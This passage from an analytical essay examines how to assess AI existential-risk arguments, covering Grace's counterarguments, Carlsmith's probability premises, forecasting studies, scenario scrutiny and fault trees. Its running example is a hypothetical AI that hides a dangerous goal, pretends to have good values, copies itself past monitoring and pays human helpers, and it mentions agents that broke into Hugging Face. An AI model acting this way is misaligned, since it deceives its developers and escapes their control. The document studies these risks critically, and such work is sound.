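Nordmann applied his criticism to AI as well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that assuming AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that we should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann objected that Bostrom treated uncertainty as sufficient reason to take something seriously. That objection is fair, but considering a possibility is a modest response to uncertainty, and progress since 2007 has made this possibility much harder to ignore. A reader who had dismissed the subject because it rested on an "if"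 would have had to reconsider.

Nordmann also argued that ethical attention is scarce and that people shouldn't waste it on incredible futures. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, draws a more limited conclusion. Philosophers may use unrealistic examples to test principles meant to hold even in extreme circumstances, but such examples are harder to justify in applied ethics, where they can do harm by diverting attention from more urgent issues.

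Rebecca Roache replied to the critics of speculation in 2008. Grunwald cites her paper among those that made the debate more discriminating, and finds that speculative elements have a place in that debate. One difficulty for Nordmann's position is that people need some view of what is coming to decide which issues are urgent. If they wait until a technology exists, they may also be too late to influence its design.

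### Answering the argument instead of the story

A critic can save a lot of work by identifying the premises a scenario illustrates and ignoring the other details. In the five-step example, the critic can ignore the data centres and hired helpers. The premises are that companies can't tell which goals training produces and that competition makes them use the systems anyway. These aren't enough to show that a company will give power to a system with a dangerous goal. The argument also needs the premise that training produces dangerous goals often enough for a company to end up with such a system.

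Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, looked for gaps of this kind. Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, first stated the basic case for existential risk ("x-risk") as three premises:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. The outcomes that such systems want will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe.
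3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control from people.

Grace pointed out that "goal-directed" in the first premise can mean different things. A system that always does whatever best serves a single aim would have reason to control every resource it could reach. Customers may prefer a much milder system, such as one that follows thousands of rules for tidying a house and never looks for a new way to do it. The argument fails if companies have reason to build the mild kind and only the extreme kind is dangerous.

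On the second premise, Grace argued that an AI system's values don't have to match ours perfectly. People's values differ too, and most of us don't regard a future shaped by other people as a catastrophe. Nobody knows how close the values need to be. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving out just one human value, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compared this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong, yet AI systems trained on pictures of faces very rarely leave out the nose.

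Grace allowed for an exception to her point about faces. Training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the right values, and then its real goals could be almost anything. Step 2 of the five-step example describes such a system, so a critic who finds her point convincing should concentrate on that step.

Grace also described what the world might look like if each gap mattered, which makes her counterarguments easier to check. One description, which now looks doubtful, is of a world where customers mostly want systems that turn an input into an output, as image generators do, and few that pursue goals. Companies have since put a great deal of work into agents, including the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Grace claimed only to have found gaps, and said that other writers might already have filled some of them.

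### Finding the premise that differs

Two people can agree on most of an argument and still reach opposite conclusions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions on AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and sorted the premises into five types. The table applies their types to premises from the five-step example.

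| Premise | Type | What could help to settle a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't yet tell which goals a system has | Factual | Collecting data on existing systems |
| A leading company will have a close competitor | Forecast | Waiting, or studying the industry |
| Competition makes companies relax their checks | Causal | Comparing companies under more and less pressure |
| A goal is "dangerous" if the system would resist shutdown to pursue it | Definitional | Agreeing on what the word means |
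| Avoiding a loss of control is worth a long delay | Evaluative | Negotiation |

Speakers left at least one premise unstated for 76% of the 1,943 conclusions in the interviews. They stated more than 90% of their factual premises but left out about 40% of their definitions and value judgements. Someone who checks only the facts in an argument can easily miss these omissions.

On existential risk, the optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what. One comparison is between the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and says that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to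 stay free of errors for a hundred years or more. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

Answering these questions would leave LeCun and Yampolskiy with much less to argue about, though their conclusions are already less directly opposed than they sound. Yampolskiy says nobody can guarantee safety forever, while LeCun says the risk is manageable. These claims can both be true, just as engineers can manage the risk of a bridge falling without being able to guarantee that it will stand forever.

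Reconstructing an argument's premises can help a critic refute it, or refute a premise that many scenarios share. It takes longer than Hansson's tests, and the critic may supply a missing premise that the author would reject. Koçak and colleagues had two human coders check whether language models had properly extracted the reasoning of thirty speakers. Koçak and colleagues didn't assess whether the premises were sound, so a reader who knows exactly where two experts differ still has to decide which of them is right.

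### Is the world in equilibrium?

A scenario can also be used to test somebody else's proposal. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) invites people who propose AI policies to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. If they can't, something is probably wrong with the policy. This differs from scenario planning, in which people explore many possible futures to prepare for them.

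While writing, the author keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in *equilibrium*, meaning that everyone has already taken the actions that best serve their interests, given what others are doing and the limits they face. If somebody in the story has an obvious move and doesn't make it, the author has to explain why or change the story. The AI Futures Project gives examples of six weaknesses this can expose.

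| Weakness | Proposal | Problem that the scenario reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant words without content | Develop AGI democratically, with many nations | The author may not know who would do what |
| Bad analogy | Retrain workers, as after earlier automation | AI can soon do the new jobs too |
| Unexamined consequences | Beat China to AGI | Nobody has decided what to do with the lead |
| Optimistic assumptions | Sign an international safety agreement | The countries were racing and look for ways out |
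| Inconsistency | Agree on a US–Chinese pause before superhuman coders exist | Much of the technology for checking compliance doesn't exist yet |
| Missing the main problem | Make AI companies liable for harm | A company two months ahead of a rival still has to choose between a risky system and losing its lead |

The fifth example comes from the project's own work. While drafting a scenario, its members noticed the problem with the pause and added an urgent programme to develop the checking technology. They say this changed their policy priorities as well as the story.

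Suppose someone responds to the five-step example by proposing a law that requires a person to approve every important action of an AI system that runs a data centre. In the first draft of this scenario, the law passes and the danger is over. But the company still faces pressure from a close competitor, so it hires one employee to approve ten thousand actions a day without reading them. The proposer then limits the number of approvals per person, and the company moves its data centres abroad. After a few rounds of revision, the proposal is either much better or clearly hopeless.

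The equilibrium question also applies to the catastrophe. In step 5 the copies earn money and pay people, while governments, banks and rival AI companies have strong reasons to trace the payments and stop them. The author has to explain why they don't try or why they fail. The earlier reassuring story, in which competitors adopt a new safety method, has the same problem if the method slows them down.

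One reader objected that a scenario in which everyone follows their incentives may be less realistic, because political leaders often act from ego or on a whim. The AI Futures Project accepts that people don't always act in their own interests, because of ignorance or poor coordination, for example, but wants authors to explain why when they don't. This seems fair. OpenAI paused part of its training in 2026 despite the competition, and an author who had written that into a scenario would have owed readers an explanation.

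The project admits four costs.

- *Getting hung up on specifics.* A story follows one path and doesn't show how confident the author is in each part or which details matter, so readers may argue about trivia. Footnotes and supplements can help.
- *Time.* A busy policymaker can scan a list of principles much faster than a scenario.
- *Illusory confidence.* Authors may feel surer of their views after writing everything out, even though they are still confused about parts that they glossed over. The project hopes that outside reviewers will find these.
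- *Anchoring.* Authors may rely too much on the one future they have described. The simulation heuristic makes this worse, because they can now imagine that future so easily.

Illusory confidence may be the hardest problem to avoid because, like any scenario writer, an author who wants a policy to succeed can fill its gaps with convenient assumptions. The AI Futures Project says that passing the test isn't enough to make a policy good, and compares the test to requiring a construction firm to submit a blueprint with its bid. Having a hostile reader check the scenario would make the test much stricter.

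Failing the test can also be misleading. Liability does little in a story like *AI 2027*, where a company may lose control of its system within months. It might do much more if the main danger is criminals misusing AI, since courts could still make companies pay. Betz warns against judging a policy by comparison with a single imagined future. The German government's advisers did this in 2010, when they compared plans to extend the life of nuclear power stations with only one scenario without the extension. The AI Futures Project recognises that people may reject the scenario it used against liability, and sees discussing which futures are plausible as part of the method's purpose. Its article gives examples but doesn't report any trial of whether policies work better after going through this process.

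### Tabletop exercises

In a *tabletop exercise*, several people play out a scenario, each in a different role. For the five-step example, one player could run the company and others the competitor, the government, the security team and the AI system. The company's player has to decide whether to hand over the data centres without knowing what the competitor will do. The security player wants to win, so they will look for ways to detect the copying, including some that a single author might have overlooked. The AI Futures Project runs such an exercise and says it produces scenarios roughly in equilibrium, because the players follow the goals and incentives of their roles.

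A tabletop exercise takes several people's time, and they learn mostly about decisions. If the players find an easy way to stop the AI's copies, the author can no longer assume that nobody would think of it. But when the AI player announces that the system copies itself, somebody has to rule on whether the copying works, and that person knows no more than the author did. The organisers also decide what the AI player wants, so if they assign a hidden goal at the start, the game can't provide evidence that training produces one. If ten games all end in a takeover, the reason may only be that the players had read the same scenarios.

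### Sets of contrasting scenarios

An author can reduce the risk of anchoring by writing several scenarios that differ on the most uncertain points. In the five-step example, these might be whether tests can reveal a hidden goal and whether the company reports the results honestly, which gives four combinations. Suppose a government plans to let AI systems run data centres only after the company has tested them. The plan works if the tests are good and the company is honest. If the tests are good but the company hides bad results, the government needs outside testers. If the tests can't reveal the goal, the system passes and everyone becomes more confident in it, whether or not the company is honest. A single scenario wouldn't have shown both problems, which need different fixes.

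Even a careful set of scenarios can mislead people. Betz describes a German minister who had a report estimating that dismantling the country's nuclear power stations would cost between €29.9 billion and €77.4 billion. The energy companies had set aside €38.3 billion, and the minister announced that this was enough, which was true only near the bottom of the range. Counting scenarios can mislead too. If eight out of ten published scenarios end in an AI takeover, that doesn't make the probability of a takeover 80%, because authors don't choose their plots at random.

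A few extreme scenarios also don't mark the limits of what can happen. Germany's electricity regulator required planners to work with four scenarios meant to cover the whole probable range. Betz points out that a plan can give acceptable results in all four and still fail in a future between them. Five uncertain points with two possibilities each give 32 combinations, and few authors would write that many stories and few people would read them. A set of scenarios is therefore more useful for finding faults in a plan than for proving that the plan is safe.

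## What do probability estimates add?

When a reader sorts the claims in a takeover scenario into possible, impossible and merely stated, most end up in the last group. A government can't prepare for every merely stated danger, so it needs some idea of how likely each one is. Many people in the AI debate offer a single number, their *P(doom)*, which is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This number takes even less time to produce than a scenario, and a critic who is given only the number has no reasoning to examine.

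### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first released as a draft in April 2021, Carlsmith tried to give critics something to examine by splitting his probability estimate into six premises about the period up to 2070. The report concerns AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He gives each premise a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

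1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
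6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Multiplying the six gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%.

Carlsmith called this estimate "highly-unstable". A reader quoted in the draft's forum discussion, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, pointed out that it meant being 95% sure that no such disaster would happen by 2070, which seemed to the reader like "an awful lot of confidence". A year later Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to the summary *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*.

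Carlsmith accepted that his method might commit the multiple-stage fallacy, in which multiplying the probabilities of many stages makes an event look too unlikely. But he thought that treating a claim as a single step can hide how many conditions it depends on. He said in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that he had added an appendix restating the argument with fewer premises.

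Breaking up the claim also lets researchers study one part at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with a list of its own and covers only some of them.

### The same premises with other numbers

Carlsmith's reviewers gave their own probabilities for the six premises. Later, the company Good Judgment put the same questions to superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting contests. The table shows Carlsmith's original numbers, the superforecasters' medians from May 2023, and the answers of three reviewers: the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad, and Daniel Kokotajlo.

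| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Wallace | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 10% | 77% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 30% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% | 90% | 30% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 75% | 95% | 0.5% |
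| 6. This is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% | No answer | 98% | 98% |
| Product of the answers | 5% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 2% | 65% | 0.00002% |

The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from one in five million (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares). The method barely limits the estimate a reviewer can reach, as with the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues.

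Breaking an estimate into steps shows where people disagree. Wallace and the superforecasters gave similar overall probabilities for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would build the AI systems in question by 2070, but thought they would probably take over if they started doing serious damage. The superforecasters expected the systems to exist and people to stop them. Two people who both say "about 1%" may therefore want quite different policies.

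Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed less about AI progress than the gap between their totals suggests. The superforecasters gave the first three premises, taken together, twice the probability Carlsmith did, and the last three about one-fiftieth. Arguing about how soon powerful AI will arrive would not reduce their disagreement. They may not disagree about the future on the sixth premise, because Carlsmith thinks it is largely a question of ethics.

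In two columns, the overall estimate is well above the product. Kokotajlo said he was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. The superforecasters' gap also has a mathematical explanation, because the product of medians doesn't always equal the median of the products. Suppose three people answer two questions. One says 10% and 90%, another says 90% and 10%, and the third says 10% to both. The median answer to each question is 10%, and multiplying these gives 1%. But their individual products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

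Carlsmith wrote in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the results had lowered his confidence slightly. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their numbers on questions about events decades away, where their record is less proven. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower estimates than his.

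### Fault trees

Carlsmith's premises form a single chain. To include alternative routes, analysts can draw a *fault tree*, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the events that could cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that the method helps analysts identify what could make a whole system fail and estimate how likely that is. An AND gate in the diagram means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If the events are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of their probabilities, and the probability at an OR gate is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each event doesn't happen.

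Step 4 of the five-step example could be a small fault tree. With the same numbers as before, an OR gate combines the two ways the system could be copied, by itself (60%) or through an employee (50%), and gives 80%. If monitoring must also fail, and has a 30% chance of failing, an AND gate gives 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%.

Analysts next look for *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that cause the disaster. There are two here: the system copies itself and monitoring fails, or an employee copies it and monitoring fails. Monitoring failure is in both, which suggests working on monitoring first. Making it impossible for the system to copy itself lowers the probability of disaster from 24% to 15%, while halving the chance that monitoring fails lowers it to 12%. The numbers are invented, but given these numbers, a company can use the tree, unlike a scenario, to work out which of the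 two safeguards would help more.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the method to an AI system that repeatedly improves itself until it is far more capable than people. Their diagram includes features of the AI, human decisions about developing and managing it, and measures that might prevent a catastrophe. It provides a structure for estimating the risk but does not estimate it. Publishing a tree also lets critics point to a missing branch or a wrong gate without having to rebut a whole story.

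A fault tree contains only the branches someone has thought of. The usual arithmetic can also mislead if several events share a cause. For example, an AI system clever enough to persuade an employee may also be clever enough to fool the monitoring. Few analyses of catastrophic AI risk include a fault tree with credible numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that existing analyses are difficult to use directly for deciding which safeguards to prioritize or what level of risk to accept.

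### Eight weeks of argument

People might give such different numbers simply because they haven't heard each other's arguments. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters discussed the chances of human extinction and still disagreed at the end. But a participant who commented on Carlsmith's post about the superforecasters said that "barely any arguing happened" in their group.

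The institute's next study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), gave people more time. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Half of the 22 participants were worried about AI and half were sceptical. The worried participants were experts on the subject, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, discussed it and made forecasts.

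| Median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

After eight weeks the worried group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the strongest, which is close to step 4 of the five-step example, was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap of about twenty percentage points by only about one.

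The groups in the study differed more about the distant future and how to reason than about the next few years. The sceptics put more weight on the observation that the world usually changes slowly and wanted strong evidence for an exception, while the worried group put more weight on arguments about what very capable systems would do. The study found little sign that misunderstandings or different near-term expectations explained their disagreement.

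The groups were much closer on a broader question, the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. The sceptics put it at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Many of the sceptics therefore mainly doubted that AI would destroy humanity this century, but were not confident that it would turn out well.

The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show what experts in general think. It does suggest that a longer discussion is unlikely to produce an agreed estimate.

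### When AGI arrives is a separate question

The institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covers a panel surveyed in April and May about when AGI will arrive. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, an AI has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

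People who quote the year 2050 often leave out the "if". Together, the expert medians imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). The definition of AGI matters too. In Good Judgment's project, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, but an 80% chance that the systems in Carlsmith's first premise would be possible by then. Carlsmith noted that the definitions differ, but he wasn't sure that this explained so large a gap.

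To get a probability of catastrophe from these figures, we also need the probability of a catastrophe if AGI arrives. Two people who accept the 80% forecast of AGI's arrival can therefore reach very different estimates. If one thinks AGI would have a 25% chance of destroying humanity, the result is 20%, the worried group's final estimate. If the other puts that chance at 0.15%, the result is 0.12%, the sceptics' estimate.

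One advantage of arrival forecasts is that events can correct them before it is too late. The institute has already said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. This is a reason to expect AGI sooner than the panel does, but it doesn't show whether the 25% or the 0.15% estimate is closer to the truth.

### Storytellers and underwriters

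All these estimates concern dangers that somebody has already described. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find new dangers and estimate their probabilities. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". A catastrophe leaves the last group when somebody imagines it or when it happens, so analysts who rely only on the past have to wait for it to happen.

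Their model is an exercise in which the US government asks insurers about terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb with radioactive caesium goes off at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the amount of explosive and the wind direction specified. The insurers calculate what they would have to pay, even though no such attack has ever happened.

For AI, one group would write a similarly detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of *underwriters*, people who assess risks for insurers, would estimate its probability over a given period and the losses if it happened. The organisers would combine these estimates with data on real events, publish the totals and start another round. A company or government could then use the totals to make decisions.

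To add up the losses, Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model called a *compound Poisson process*. The total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. Both are random. Catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate, and the chance of one next year doesn't depend on how long ago the last one was. If the rate is λ per year and the average loss is ξ, the expected loss over t years is λ × t × ξ. For example, suppose the underwriters expect a certain kind of attack once every 50 years and an average loss of $40 billion. The expected loss is then $800 million a year, or $8 billion over ten years, even though there is an 82% chance that no attack happens in those ten years.

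Analysts who don't speculate will miss some of this. If they think of only a quarter of the imagined risk, their estimate is too low by $600 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but it depends on the favourable assumptions that underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero and that analysts who don't speculate can't estimate the imagined events better than those who do. If underwriters tend to exaggerate, every new story adds to the error. Suppose the organisers collect 200 stories, each with a loss of $100 billion, and the underwriters put every annual probability 0.1 percentage points too high. The total is then too high by $20 billion a year.

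Independence between the two groups matters because the writers want their story to work, and after weeks of making each step plausible they will find it easy to imagine. Underwriters who had no part in writing it are freer to conclude that it will almost never happen. In the cases Carpenter and colleagues work through, the process can correct an inflated fear when the storytellers are anxious and the underwriters calm, but it can lead a regulator to ban something harmless when both groups are anxious. Even independent underwriters have to read the story, so the simulation heuristic can still affect them.

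Separating the groups also divides the work of checking, since the underwriters don't have to prove a story impossible. Detailed stories help the underwriters and can also show where somebody could have prevented the disaster.

Carpenter and colleagues point out several weaknesses. Real catastrophes may come in clusters, for example when attackers discover a new method. Storytellers may favour dramatic events or ones that resemble past events. A hostile AI system could read the published scenarios and choose a plan that isn't among them, so some scenarios might have to stay secret. Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of the process, which is still a proposal, and say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to try it. The terrorism exercise is the closest working example, but insurers in that exercise mainly estimate losses, and for AI the probabilities are more doubtful than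 the losses.

### Can anyone check a small probability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody should base policy on these numbers. *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) describes three ways to estimate a probability. Forecasters can count past cases, as car insurers do with accidents, or calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they use the laws of motion to estimate the chance of an asteroid impact. Extinction caused by AI has neither past cases nor a reliable theory, so forecasters can only use the third method, their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the result as a feeling expressed as a number.

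Superforecasters have good records, but mostly on questions about much more common events in the near future. Those records are weak evidence of their skill with very small probabilities, partly because of how contests score forecasts. Many use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 0.01% chance and a forecaster says 1%. The forecast is a hundred times too high, but on average the error adds only (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001, to the score. Being ten percentage points wrong on an ordinary question adds a hundred times as much, so a forecaster could inflate every small risk and still win the contest.

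Counting events doesn't reveal the error quickly either. If the forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and every forecast is right, there is still a 5% chance that none of the events happens.

The Brier score gives the same small penalty for saying 0.01% when the true probability is 1% as for saying 1% when it is 0.01%. Another common rule, the logarithmic score, penalises the understatement nearly four times as heavily as the exaggeration, so an uncertain forecaster has some reason to aim high. The sceptics' 0.12% is therefore as untested as the worried group's 20%, and scoring rules are a reason to distrust both numbers but not to assume that the true risk is small.

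Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The argument is strongest against drastic measures, such as a ban on AI research. But a government that decides not to act is also relying on a disputed belief about the risk.

For some decisions, a rough number is enough. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and would remove one hundredth of the risk that AI kills everyone alive today. If we count 8 billion lives at $1 million each, the programme is worth its cost as long as the risk is above

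$10 billion / (0.01 × $8 quadrillion) = 0.0125%.

Both groups in the institute's study gave higher estimates than that, so their disagreement wouldn't matter here. It would matter for a measure costing a thousand times as much, which would be justified only if the risk were at least 12.5%. The calculation also relies on a guess that the programme removes one hundredth of the risk, which nobody has measured.

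### Is one per cent a modest guess?

If a possible loss is large enough, even a very small probability of it can justify spending money to prevent it. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell used this point to defend *longtermism*, the view that we should give great weight to people who might live in the distant future. Some longtermists believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", with a high risk of extinction now but a very low one for millions of years if we survive. If they are right, preventing extinction this century would protect an enormous number of future lives. Chappell wrote that critics can't dismiss this argument just by showing that a time of perils is unlikely, because even a 1% chance of one would make the stakes extremely high on average.

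Thorstad, who gave the lowest total in the table, calls this kind of argument the *nontrivial probability gambit*. He considers the time of perils implausible to begin with and thinks its defenders have offered too little evidence for it. Assigning it 1% doesn't supply that evidence, because anyone can assign 1% to any claim. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas songs for ever. Countless such futures are conceivable and at most one can come true, so most of them must have extremely small probabilities, and 1% is not a modest starting point.

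Thorstad also argues that each time people repeat this move, the conclusion becomes less probable. If a conclusion depends on five independent assumptions and its defender gives each one a 1% probability, the probability that all five are true is one in ten billion.

Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him, and that the 1% was only an illustration meant to correct a mistake about averages. Suppose we are 99% confident in a theory that puts the value of preventing extinction at 1, and give 1% to a theory that puts it at a million. The average is about 10,000, so it would be wrong to use only the theory we think is true. Chappell added that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible at the start. He argued that neither side is correct by default, so anyone who wants to persuade the other side has to offer an argument. In his view, refusing to give a number amounts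 to treating the risk as zero.

The two positions are compatible. Chappell is right about how to calculate an average, but the calculation doesn't show whether 1% is a sensible input, which is what Thorstad questions. Thorstad's demand for reasons also applies to his own estimates. In Carlsmith's table, Thorstad gave the third premise a probability of 0.1%. He wrote in his review that he wanted a stronger positive argument that AI systems would tend to seek power. The lack of such an argument explains why he wasn't convinced, but it isn't enough to justify being 99.9% sure that the premise is false.

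Chappell has argued separately that reasonable people should give at least a 1% chance to superintelligence arriving within the next decade, and that we can't be confident of surviving it. An AI researcher replied that there are many possible decades, so the chance for any one of them should start far below 1%. Chappell answered that the present decade isn't typical, because AI has recently made surprising progress and a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. He gave reasons for his number, as Thorstad asks, and the researcher could dispute them by arguing that recent progress doesn't lead towards superintelligence.

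### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss can lead to absurd decisions. In Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but he can't say that the promise has a probability of exactly zero, so the mugger only has to raise the offer. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger has magic powers, a promise of a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life is worth a thousand days on average, so he hands over his wallet.

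Pascal's mugging is an extreme case of a story being easier to tell than to refute. The mugger can multiply his promised reward by a thousand in a second, but Pascal would need new evidence to cut his probability that the mugger will keep the promise by the same factor. An author could likewise raise the stakes of an AI scenario by adding more future victims.

Philosophers have proposed several ways out, each with a difficulty.

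- *Limit how much any outcome can be worth.* The mugger can then no longer raise his offer without end. But close to the limit, saving twice as many people would count as hardly any better.
- *Ignore probabilities below some threshold.* The mathematician Émile Borel suggested one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested about one in two quadrillion. The difficulty is that a large risk can consist of many small ones. If there are 20,000 independent routes to a disaster, each with a probability of one in two million, someone who uses Borel's threshold would ignore them all, although together they have a probability of about 1%.
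- *Lower the probability as the promise grows.* Someone who offers a thousand times as much becomes at least a thousand times less believable. This works well when a stranger can choose any number he likes. It works less well for a disaster that would kill everyone alive, because nobody invented the size of the world's population.
- *Look for an opposite possibility.* Another mugger might punish Pascal for giving in, and the two could cancel out. As with Hansson's test of alternative effects, this helps only if there is no better reason to believe in one than in the other.

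An argument about a small risk isn't automatically a case of Pascal's mugging. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point out that a 35-mile bicycle ride carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks wearing a helmet is fanatical. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is more than a thousand times higher.

A reader can test an argument for action by counting only the people who are alive now. The $10 billion safety programme passes this test if the risk is at least 0.0125%, and the sceptics' estimate is 0.12%. Thorstad's estimate of one in five million is more than 600 times too low, so the programme's supporters would have to rely on the number of people who might live in the future, which they can make as large as they like.

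## How does the asymmetry shape public and expert debate?

*AI 2027* had already reached a large audience when titotal published his critique of it in June 2025. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a post from the scenario's first weeks, the AI Futures Project reported almost a million visitors to its website and 166,000 views of one interview. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours later made a video about the scenario, expecting 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December 2025, it had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of watch time, or roughly nine minutes per view, according to Messinger (2025) in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*. Making the video took about $50,000 and 450 hours of staff time. It had passed ten million views by March 2026, as Messinger and Floyd (2026) reported in *New Video*.

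These are counts of visits and views, and nobody knows how many people read the scenario to the end. Rodriguez and Cox write that millions read it but give no count. Several Chinese posts gave the same wrong length for the report, 76 pages instead of 71, which suggests that their authors copied one another.

No comparable figure exists for titotal's critique. When Zvi Mowshowitz responded to it, it had a vote score of 273 on the forum LessWrong and 213 on the Effective Altruism Forum, which he considered very high. Even at a thousand readers per point, it would have had 486,000 readers, about a twentieth of the video's views. Other critics had bigger platforms. The YouTube channel AI Explained and a podcast by Nate Silver and the writer Maria Konnikova each summarised and criticised the scenario.

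Caveats can also disappear as a story spreads. One critic complained that the 80,000 Hours video didn't make clear how much the forecast depends on its authors' guesses. Viewers who never open the supporting documents have no other way to find that out.

### The vice president reads a scenario

US vice president JD Vance is the official best known to have read *AI 2027*. In a May 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #117*, Vance said he had "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", meaning Kokotajlo. Axios' *First look* (2026) also names him as a reader. The interview took place a month before titotal's critique, so Vance read the scenario without it.

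Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some forum readers took this as proof that the scenario had failed, since Vance was still thinking about a race with China. Others thought it remarkable that he hadn't immediately rejected a pause. Neither side can know what he would have said if he hadn't read the scenario. On jobs, he disagreed with the pessimists and repeated the familiar point that the number of bank tellers grew after cash machines arrived.

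The AI Futures Project didn't expect a large audience to change the public's priorities quickly. It predicted that in 2027 only 4% of Americans would tell Gallup that AI was the country's most important problem. Climate change had recently scored 1% on the same question.

In July 2026 the project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that *AI 2027* had spread further than its authors expected and that he thought it had helped the debate. He was also encouraged that, after the new scenario appeared, 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition saying the government should be able to slow AI development. He didn't claim the scenario had led them to sign. The Hugging Face break-in happened in the same month and could have worried them just as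 much.

### A fictional crash and a real one

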